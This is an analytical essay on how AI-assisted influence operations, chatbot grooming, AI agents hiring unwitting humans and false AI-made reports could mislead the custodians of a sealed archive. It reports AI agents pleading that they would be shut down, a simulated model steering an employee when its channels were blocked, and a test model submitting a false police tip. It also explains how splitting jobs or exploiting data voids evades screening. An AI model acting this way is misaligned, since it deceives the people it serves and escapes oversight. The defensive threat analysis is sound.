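A column credited to one of the seven, Ervin Hoskins, can be traced to a reader. His portrait was made with OpenAI's image tools, and someone using his name sent the column, about the cost of the war, to PeaceVoice, a small progressive think tank in Oregon. Its director, Tom Hastings, thought the column was genuine, and PeaceVoice offered it to the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people.

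The Star's editor, David Adlerstein, had received PeaceVoice columns for years and usually left them out because his readers lean Republican. He ran this one because he found it thought-provoking and not a strident attack on President Trump. He saw no need to check the author, since the column came from an organisation he knew. A reader then wrote a letter to the editor about it, which Adlerstein told the Post was unusual for an opinion piece on a national subject.

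Two honest people lent Hoskins their credibility. Hastings read the column and judged it acceptable, and Adlerstein trusted PeaceVoice because he had known it for a long time. Neither confirmed who the author was, though a reader of the Star could reasonably have assumed that someone had. The engineer and the consultant in the invented archive example pass on a warning about the seals in much the same way.

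The column's moderation also helped it get published. Hastings said he would never publish anything favourable to Iran and had found only legitimate criticism of the war in Hoskins's work. An editor screening for propaganda would have had little to object to, because plenty of Americans sincerely held the same opinion; the deception was in the byline. A column urging the five custodians to be patient, or to hurry, could likewise mislead them without containing a false statement for them to catch.

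Other outlets lent the articles varying degrees of credibility. Middle East Monitor, a London-based site, published at least 21 articles under four of the names. Daily Kos, a progressive American site, published Hoskins only in its community section, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts beforehand, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A reader who sees the link shared elsewhere may not notice that it leads to a community post. Some outlets also promoted the articles on their own social media accounts. According to CNN's reporting in Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, none of the publications OpenAI identified appeared to be a major mainstream news organisation, though some had large audiences.

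Hoskins claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency page placed his account in Iran, and X's equivalent page showed that his account there connected through an app for West Asia. This information was available to check at least by the time OpenAI investigated. Hastings now says he would insist on a video call before accepting anything more from Hoskins, and calls this the best he can do for the moment. A video call would stop an author who cannot appear, but an operator could hire somebody to take it.

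### Comments that hardly anyone answered

After the articles came out, the operators asked ChatGPT to write social media comments that would look like readers' reactions. CNA reports that the comments OpenAI found typically drew views, likes and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators' internal reports used a misleading calculation that made the results look better.

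Each outlet had given their articles an audience and a reputation, which the accounts posting the comments lacked. An Iranian campaign had a similar problem in 2024, when its operators used ChatGPT to fill five of their own websites that posed as news outlets. Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT* reports that most of the campaign's social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. Articles in real outlets seem to reach more people, although the 2026 group also had a war to write about, which would have made editors more interested in the subject.

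How much AI contributed is debatable. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, OpenAI's view is that AI gave both groups speed and fluent language, but their methods largely resembled those of older campaigns. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it gave them English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar operation would have struggled much more to achieve this a few years ago. Both views can be right, since a foreign writer's awkward English used to be one of the things that made editors suspicious.

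Even the unsuccessful comments did some damage. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, told the Post that members of his site already accuse one another of being bots when they disagree, and that an operation like this makes the problem worse. Public debate about an archive could deteriorate in the same way, with custodians dismissing frightened citizens as sock puppets.

### A research centre with real employees

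Dark Clark is named after Mia Clark, an invented person whom the Russian operators presented as head of the Social Research Center. The centre described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Posing as Clark, the operators hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman). The staff interviewed regional experts and wrote reports. OpenAI found more than 60 articles that the centre had published.

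The operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports that discussed salaries and hiring and firing decisions. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by NBC News, says these details led OpenAI's investigators to conclude that the Russians probably controlled the centre and were not merely watching it or working for it. The evidence that the employees knew nothing is weaker, because it also comes mostly from the operators. OpenAI says only that "the available evidence suggests" they were unaware.

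If the employees did not know about the operation, they were its best asset. OpenAI had exposed a much cheaper Russian front in August 2026, the International Burke Institute, which called itself an Israeli expert community. OpenAI sampled 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of real academics' work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute's website also listed as affiliates at least three current and former experts of an American think tank who had never heard of it.

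One email to a listed expert would have exposed the Burke Institute. But a researcher at the Social Research Center, if asked, would have honestly confirmed that the centre existed, paid its staff and did real research. Background checks on those employees would have found nothing wrong. Somebody would have had to ask who Mia Clark was and where the money came from to find the deception, and an employee with a regular salary has little reason to press either question.

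It is unclear how research on the Indian diaspora helped a campaign mainly against Ukraine. The operators may have been building a reputation to use later. This approach would suit an attacker interested in an archive, because a respectable institute could interview preservation experts and publish sound work for years before anyone behind it wanted a favour. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for single tasks, is a quicker way to employ somebody who doesn't know the client, but a permanent staff gives an organisation a history that outsiders can verify.

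### Forged letters to schools

Dark Clark's operators spread their widest-reaching story without the research centre. According to their reports, they set up an email address imitating the regional education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him for seeking independence, while many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs.

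The Peruvian outlet Extra covered one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera. The teachers' part mattered most, because once they had held the event, reporters could describe it accurately. A fact-checker who called the school would have heard that the event was real and that the authority had ordered it.

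The operators claimed a similar success in Ecuador, where forged messages supposedly led schools to hold ceremonies of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, founder of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found Ecuadorian news reports that matched the claim, as well as a denial from the education ministry, according to Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*.

During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group spread a fake recording of a state water company employee warning that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government officially denied it. Such a story is hard for the authorities to answer, because silence may look like confirmation and a denial spreads the rumour to people who had not heard it.

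The operators' word is the only evidence for much of this, and they were unreliable. According to CNA, they even asked ChatGPT to look for local events they could pass off as their own work. OpenAI confirmed that the Peruvian and Polish stories existed, but the claim that forged emails caused the school events depends more on the operators' reports, which they wrote to impress their superiors. Forged emails are still the most likely explanation, since a school in Peru had little reason of its own to celebrate Bandera.

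### Why OpenAI rated them five and four

OpenAI graded both operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator. It runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign has spread beyond the accounts that started it. In Category 1, the material stays within one community on one platform. Category 2 covers campaigns that run on several platforms without spreading to outsiders, and campaigns that spread to outsiders on only one platform. A campaign reaches Category 3 when real people spread it on several platforms, Category 4 when it crosses into mainstream media, and Category 5 when politicians or celebrities take it up. Category 6 campaigns lead to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or call for violence.

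The Iranian articles received a four because established outlets published them, while the comments on their own received a two. Dark Clark received a five because politicians had responded in public, making it the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes the company as saying that its models had not generated all of the material that reached the press. If the Polish politician's proposal had become law, Dark Clark would probably have received a six.

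The rating depends on who repeated a story and where, so a high score does not mean many people believed it. The Port St. Joe Star, for example, counts as traditional media, and a politician who repeats a story because it suits an existing campaign may not have changed any opinion.

A custodian's security staff would need a different measure, because an attacker who wants three particular people to approve an opening doesn't need to reach national politicians. A Category 1 campaign, seen by only one community, would be enough if all three belonged to that community. Even a small weekly with little national influence is quite a good way to influence a custodian who lives in the town.

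### Nobody knows who was behind them

OpenAI could not identify the Iranian operators. Their activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, and OpenAI did not establish any link to the Iranian government. If they were working for hire, the client is even harder to identify, because the people typing the prompts may know only their employer.

On the Russian side, OpenAI named no state agency. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is a network that grew out of the businesses of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators also claimed credit for activities that investigators had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. These overlaps suggest a connection, but the operators also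 claimed credit for other people's work and may have done the same with Politology's. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both.

Investigators learned as much as they did because the operators used OpenAI's ChatGPT for their office work. According to KJZZ, the Russians mostly had it write reports, and only a minority of their use was to generate fake material. Linvill said this shortcut helped to get them caught. A hostile AI running on computers it controlled would not need ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. Investigators might then have only the published articles to work from, and those had already passed several editors.

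### Checking the story with a chatbot

A custodian who reads a worrying article will probably look it up. A contact ban forbids asking a chatbot, and it may also rule out ordinary search engines, since many now place an AI-written summary above the results. A custodian could still break the rule, or ask an assistant who is not under the ban to look it up.

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways, neither of which requires a person to read the false page. Developers may collect the text from the web when they train the model, and it can then persist until they train a new one. The chatbot may also find it in a live search while composing an answer, which can happen within hours of publication.

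The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people visit the sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. Its analysts tested each chatbot on 15 false claims the network had spread, presenting each claim as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed it was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%.

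Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Across the four chatbots they tested, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was doubtful. These references clustered on narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers blamed this shortage of good sources, known as a "data void", and saw little sign that anyone had successfully groomed the models.

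Much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from the questions. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or asked for help in spreading it, and NewsGuard did not publish the prompts, so nobody else could repeat the test. In a third audit, published in October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share rose from roughly a tenth for neutral questions to roughly a quarter for those written to draw out pro-Russian material. The audit counted citations, so it included accurate sentences that linked to a state news agency.

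The disagreement also shrinks when the audits are compared on the same measure. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers, or about 12%, linked to Pravda articles containing the false claims, which is fairly close to the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found. The other answers that repeated a falsehood may have drawn on sources anywhere the claim was circulating. NewsGuard's 33% is therefore good evidence that chatbots could be led to repeat Russian falsehoods in early 2025, but poor evidence of the Pravda network's own effect. Newer models have since replaced the ones in all three audits, so the exact percentages are out of date.

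A shortage of reliable pages is compatible with manipulation, because an attacker can look for a subject with few pages and publish one. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, demonstrated this in February 2026 with a page on his own website that named him as a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. This was one person's trial with a harmless joke, but a single page was enough because nobody else had written about the subject.

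Questions about a sealed archive would be more like those about Germain's hot dogs than those about the war in Ukraine, because hardly anyone publishes on the state of a particular store's seals, and secrecy keeps the number low. The 5% average therefore should not reassure its custodians much. The custodians would probably also ask leading questions, since someone who has just read that the seals are failing tends to ask why.

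An ordinary web search might not have done much better with Ervin Hoskins. It could have found articles in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor, a LinkedIn account, and profiles on X and Instagram, which together look like the record of a modestly successful freelance writer. Blocking the Pravda sites would have removed none of these results. Several reports that trace back to one author also provide little more evidence than a single report.

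## RentAHuman: people hired without knowing whom they serve

RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, and a worker may never learn who wanted a task done or why. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani built the site in a day and a half and opened it on 1 February 2026 (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*).

A developer connects an agent to the site through a programming interface, so the agent can use the site without clicking through its pages. The agent can search a directory of people by location and hourly rate and message one of them. It can also post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and choose among the applicants. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, usually a photograph, and the agent accepts it. People can post tasks too, through the site's web pages.

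### What the listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February, less than three weeks after the site opened. They separately judged whether each listing raised a security concern and disagreed on only 24. They then sorted the abuses into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price | Example |
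|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Taking photographs that record their location |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with 500 places on offer |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
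| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the client's link |

The median price across the site was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. That figure includes honest tasks, and several kinds of abuse cost less. Reconnaissance is the kind of abuse closest to the archive scenario. One reconnaissance listing was for finding a named person in San Francisco and making contact face to face.

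The total amount of abuse is less certain. The six classes contain 35 listings, but elsewhere Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive ones without explaining the difference. Some listings were also milder than their category suggests. One agent asked for someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona, at an exact time, with a cold drink, and the researchers counted this as a security concern. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook (2026) quotes more of what appears to be the same listing, in which the agent asked for somebody to bring "my human David" a Pepsi.

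Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple rules to screen listings for signs such as requests to open accounts, contact details outside the site, or many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 listings, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one harmless. The test was easy because they wrote the rules after labelling the listings and then tried them on the same 303. They also expect a careful client to evade the rules by rewording a request. Still, the site could have caught the crudest abuse with little effort, and nobody seems to have been screening the listings at the time.

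### Who was behind a listing

Of the 303 listings, 99 came through programming interfaces. The site gives each account an identifier based on how it logs in, so clients cannot easily fake it. But the identifier shows only how a listing reached the site. A person can write a short script that posts twenty tasks with no AI involved, or dictate a task to an agent and approve the wording. An AI that controls a web browser would look like an ordinary visitor. The 99 are therefore a minimum for automated listings, but some of them may not have involved any decision by an AI.

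Other evidence also points to software but does not show who chose the aim, as with MJ Rathbun's activity on GitHub. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another client's listings told workers to send their results to an address that means "this computer". That address is useless to a worker somewhere else, but it makes sense if software wrote the instructions for itself.

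An agent and its human handlers can also share control. In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea. The agent's anonymous handlers told Wilkins, the author of *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, that the agent had come up with the idea and picked the man from about 70 candidates, but that they had stepped in a few times to make sure the lobster would be safe. The agent could not see photographs or video, so it scolded the worker based on the handlers' descriptions of the results. The worker complained that he had not received his $270, but the handlers said they had sent it.

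The workers had less information than the researchers. Each listing had a field for the type of employer, which read "human" on 300 of the 303, including all 99 that came through programming interfaces. Two of the others read "other" and one read "founder". Because the field was almost always the same, it could not help workers tell a person from a machine. The displayed names did not help either, since the account with 20 listings appeared variously as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". A custodian's neighbour who had taken a job on the site could have said in good faith that a human was paying for it.

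### Many workers and little work

RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles across over 100 countries, but its home page gives no number for completed jobs. In its first weeks, the site showed more than 160,000 people signed up and only 81 agents posting work, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. By March, Becher reported over 590,000 workers and 11,300 active bounties. Tani said that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs.

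Even the supply of jobs was probably smaller than it looked. On the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the home page advertised 12,049 bounties, exactly the number of places for workers in the 303 listings they collected, some of which had room for hundreds of people. The site was therefore probably counting places rather than listings. Semafor probably repeated the same kind of figure when it reported more than 11,000 job ads that month.

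Workers had filled only about 0.8% of the places. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker assigned. These figures may leave out some unpaid work. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted, so the client got the follow without paying.

Revenue is also a poor guide to completed work. In his profile on the *RentAHuman* page of Y Combinator, a startup investor, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, but he is a founder advertising his company. According to Becher, RentAHuman sells verified accounts for $9.99 a month, so about 2,000 people looking for work could have supplied that income without an agent hiring anybody.

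Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to find work on RentAHuman and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him when he asked for $20 an hour, or when he cut his rate to $5. The best offer he found was $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but the delivery turned out to be publicity for an AI startup. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* reports that after he ignored a message about the delivery, he found ten more from the agent the next day, sent as often as every half hour. The agent then started writing to his work email.

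Agents got some useful work done. Semafor mentions one that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. But much of the activity was advertising, and anyone who needed hundreds of reliable helpers would have done badly on RentAHuman in early 2026. An attacker interested in five custodians might need only two or three helpers, and could choose from very many people with nothing to do.

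### How splitting a job hides its purpose

Seven of the listings in the study asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address where software collected it. A worker would have no reason to refuse, and the client may well have had an ordinary purpose, such as compiling a directory.

Suppose the phone call is one of three jobs. A second worker photographs the library's entrance, and a third asks the bus company which routes stop nearby. The client combines the results into a guide for visitors who use wheelchairs. None of the workers would know about the guide, because no single job reveals it. They also wouldn't know if the client wanted the same information for a bad reason.

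Vermeer and Heitzenrater hoped that recruiting people would expose an AI, but a worker who has only phoned a library has nothing to report and could add little if questioned later. A site that screens listings one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. It could compare all the listings from one account, but a client can use several accounts or several sites.

Splitting a job also makes it harder to carry out, because somebody has to plan the parts, check the answers and replace workers who don't turn up. Some steps cannot be split at all. In the invented archive, three custodians have to approve an opening, and errands done by hired workers cannot replace their approval.

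People hired for errands could still serve as honest witnesses. A worker who photographs a real crack in a wall near the store can truthfully tell a custodian about it, without knowing who wanted the photograph or what that person hoped the custodian would do. Dark Clark's unwitting staff were useful in much the same way.

### Who is guilty if nobody knew

Criminal law has long dealt with people who do harm without knowing it. Krook, writing mainly about English law, explains the innocent agent principle, under which the law treats someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime as the perpetrator. In one case Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder although he had not given the child the apple, and his wife was not guilty because she had not known about the poison.

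This works if a person did the planning. An AI is not a legal person, and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind. Its user may have asked for something lawful, its developer may not have foreseen what it would do, and the workers it hired may have known nothing. Nobody would then be responsible for the crime, an example of what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Employment and contract law have a related problem because, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), no legal system recognises an AI employer as a person.

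Krook considers five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. Liability is clear in only one, where a user deliberately has an agent commit a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine Krook finds no liability. The count exaggerates the gap in liability, because five of the 20 outcomes concern the AI itself, which no court could convict under current law in any scenario.

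Ignorance protects a worker only if it is genuine. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty through wilful ignorance. An innocent worker could also be in trouble if the user is anonymous, since the worker might be the only person the police can identify. Krook thinks the police would then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible.

Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so that a prosecutor would not have to prove intent. Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. Krook rejects punishing the AI, partly because a user could start a new copy. Strict liability might encourage workers to ask who their client is, though it seems harsh on someone earning $10 for a phone call.

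None of this would do much to protect an archive from a hostile AI acting for itself. The threat of prison may deter a person from using an agent to target a custodian, but such an AI has no user to deter, and the worker it hires may see nothing wrong with the job.

### The people around a custodian

An AI may not need to hire or deceive anyone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which a model found its own channels blocked and steered a tentatively willing employee to act. Because the researchers constructed the scenario and another AI played the employee, the simulation is evidence that a model may try to act through a person when its own channels are blocked, but not that a real employee would have gone along with it.

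A ban on contact with custodians would have forbidden that conversation only if the employee had been a custodian. A custodian's colleague could have had the same conversation and then raised the matter with the custodian in person.

Each of the five custodians has people like this nearby. One custodian's sister might ask a chatbot about the crisis every morning and repeat its answer at dinner. She may never mention the chatbot, because by then the opinion feels like her own. Neither she nor the custodian has broken any rule. A colleague who prepares the custodian's briefings might use an AI tool to summarise long reports, so the custodian reads facts the AI selected under the colleague's name.

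Contractors can get close to the store. A technician who services its pumps also works for other clients, and may know as little about some of them as the workers on RentAHuman knew about theirs. Officials can influence the custodians differently, by demanding explanations from them or appointing new ones. An official who believes the archive is in danger will use that authority to press the custodians, wherever that belief came from.

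Relatives may also receive emotional appeals that a custodian has learned to ignore. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) reported that AI agents were bombarding Futurism's journalists with requests for $20, saying that they would be shut down without it and sometimes pretending to be children. The approach was crude, and people may have set the agents up to do this, but most people's parents are less used to doubting strange email than journalists are.

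Extending the ban to everyone close to a custodian would be hard. If each of the five custodians had ten such people, another fifty would have to give up AI tools, and they would have relatives and colleagues of their own. Some of the fifty may not know they are close to a custodian. Telling them would let them be more careful about what they pass on, but it would also give an attacker fifty more people who could reveal the custodians' names.

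## Carlisle Bridge: a false image stops the trains

On the night of 3 December 2025, a British railway line closed for an hour and a half because of one false picture on social media. The person who posted it did not have to earn the railway's trust, whereas whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years earning a maintainer's.

After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District that evening, a picture spread that seemed to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, partly collapsed, with a wall broken open and debris on the ground. The fact-checking site Misbar (2025) reports that Network Rail, which operates Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately suspended all services over the bridge. A safety team inspected the bridge and found no damage. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily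 Halts Rail Services* (2025) reports that the closure ended at about 02:00. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*.

Nobody has publicly identified the picture's maker. Two weeks after the incident, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) said that the picture's origin was unverified, that the use of AI was only suspected, and that no formal investigation had begun. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the image AI-generated without qualification. The entry's summary is also labelled "AI generated". Most likely a person made the picture with an AI tool, perhaps as a joke, and there is no sign that an AI decided to post it.

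### How a real earthquake helped

The earthquake made the picture of a ruined bridge easier to believe because it explained how the damage could have happened. In an ordinary week, people would have asked what had caused it. People who had felt the tremor were probably looking for news of damage, and after midnight few people were passing the bridge who could reply that it was still standing. An earthquake of that size rarely harms a sound structure, but nobody in an office could be certain that this bridge was sound.

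Trying to verify the story could have made the picture seem more reliable. The earthquake was easy to confirm, but confirming it would not have shown that the picture was real.

The hoaxer only had to act quickly after the earthquake, without causing or predicting it. Dark Clark's operators did something similar in Bolivia, where real protests made their fake recording about the water supply plausible. The XZ attacker, by contrast, had to create the true part of the story, which was the errors in Valgrind.

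A disaster serious enough to raise the question of opening an archive would give an attacker plenty of true events to build a false message around. Suppose the power fails in all five custodians' cities. A message then arrives saying that the pumps at the store have stopped, water is rising, and the contents must come out tonight. Three custodians manage to reach each other and find that all three have lost power. They have confirmed only the power cut, which was real, but it feels like three confirmations of the message.

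### Why stopping the trains was still right

Misbar wrote that Network Rail had fallen for the hoax, and Futurism's *Train Stopping* said that officials took the picture at face value. They may have, but a controller who thought the picture was probably fake should still have stopped the trains, because the less harm a precaution does, the less evidence is needed to justify it.

Stopping the trains did little harm. In a BBC article quoted by the Hacker News user defrost, the railway expert Tony Miles points out that the trains at that hour were mainly freight and sleeper services. Sleepers normally run slowly, so they can make up lost time. Miles was more concerned about the inspection team, because the call-out could disrupt their other work for days. Network Rail complained about the cost to the taxpayer and the extra load on its frontline staff. These were real problems, but a derailment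 would have been far worse. If custodians opened an archive because of a similar picture, they could lose their only clean copies.

Stopping the trains was also easy to undo. Once the engineers had seen the bridge, the trains could run again, with little to put right apart from some late arrivals. Custodians who had opened an archive by mistake could lock it again, but they could not take back anything an attacker had copied. They might not be able to tell whether anyone had altered the contents while the material was out of the store.

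The railway could also settle the matter by sending an engineer, because the picture showed one object in a known place and someone standing beside the bridge could see whether it was accurate. According to GDN Online, a BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which helped to pick out spots that somebody might have manipulated. This was a good reason to suspect the picture, but it didn't establish that the bridge was safe for a train to cross.

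Some claims about an archive are as easy to check as the one about the bridge. If a message reports a fire at the store, someone can go and look, although a hurried visit may show a watcher where the store is. The release condition is much harder to check, because a custodian can't visit any one place and see that ordinary backups have failed across a whole region, or that a hostile AI no longer controls the machines where rebuilding would start. The custodians would have to piece that together from many people's reports, some of which the AI may have influenced, and this could take weeks.

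The custodians' closest equivalent to stopping the trains is a short pause, when nobody opens or moves anything while a trusted person goes to look. This would work well against a false report of a fire, but might only use up time if the false report is about the state of the region.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A person probably chose the false message in the Lancaster case, but in Philadelphia an AI wrote one and sent it to the police without anyone asking it to.

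At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe a suspect. The model also left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have got in touch.

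Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. Anthropic had instructed it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms. From the transcript, Anthropic concludes that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view. An accident is easier to believe because, in another test, Anthropic asked the same model to stop before the final step of a form, and the model submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

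The AI acted by itself in that no person chose the false statement, but it does not seem to have been trying to get anything from the police. The case is therefore weak evidence about deliberate attacks, but better evidence of how easily a machine can send a message through a channel meant for human witnesses. A custodian's office with a public enquiry form could receive such a message too.

The tip did no known harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam. If the blank contact fields were the reason, a tip with an invented name and phone number might have reached a detective.

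The false tip went unnoticed for much longer. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the tests. The company told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police accept that their own safeguards limited the effect, but still consider it serious that an AI made up information and presented it as coming from someone who knew about a homicide.

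Both can be right about Philadelphia. An archive's planners should worry more about how the tip was discovered, because the police learned of it only when the company that ran the model told them. A hostile AI would have no reason to disclose a false report, which could stay in the recipients' files until somebody later mistook it for real evidence.

### Intelligence about a Chinese ship

A false report that reaches decision-makers as official intelligence can get much further than an anonymous tip. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes one that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

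Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest, supplied by Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence, mostly intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

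Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had begun preparing to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked at the report more closely only shortly before the operation. They called it off after finding that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

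It is not publicly known who these officials were or what made them look again. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is also no information about which checks, if any, came earlier. The analyst may not have realised that the chatbot had introduced an error. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not comment, and Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the region, did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the report "almost started a war", but the story depends on four unnamed people, and the boarding may have been less close than this suggests.

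If the account is accurate, asking where the report had come from was the check that worked. The officials could not easily inspect the cargo, because that meant boarding the ship, and they were trying to decide whether to take that risk. Network Rail, by contrast, could examine the bridge without running a train over it. Custodians could face the officials' harder problem if the only sure way to learn whether the machines at a rebuilding site were clean was to take the archive's software there and try it.

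Nobody has reported any attacker in this case. A person used an AI and trusted it, and the standard format then hid the chatbot's part from the report's readers, though nobody intended it to. A custodian whose colleague prepares briefings with an AI tool would have to ask how the colleague produced each one, even when it looked like the last fifty good ones. Officials told CNN that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

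### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, the authority that people were supposed to believe, sent a false alert to mobile phones and television stations across the state. The agency warned that a ballistic missile was approaching and that people should take shelter at once. The alert ended with the words "This is not a drill." No AI or attacker was involved.

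The evidence here is much better than for the Chinese ship. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, investigated, and its *Preliminary Report* (2018) lists interviews with the agency's employees, makers of alert software and wireless companies. The agency had been running a drill. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the officer who sent the alert had not heard or understood that the drill was a test, and believed the missile was real. The night and day shift supervisors had also misunderstood each other, which left the drill without enough supervision.

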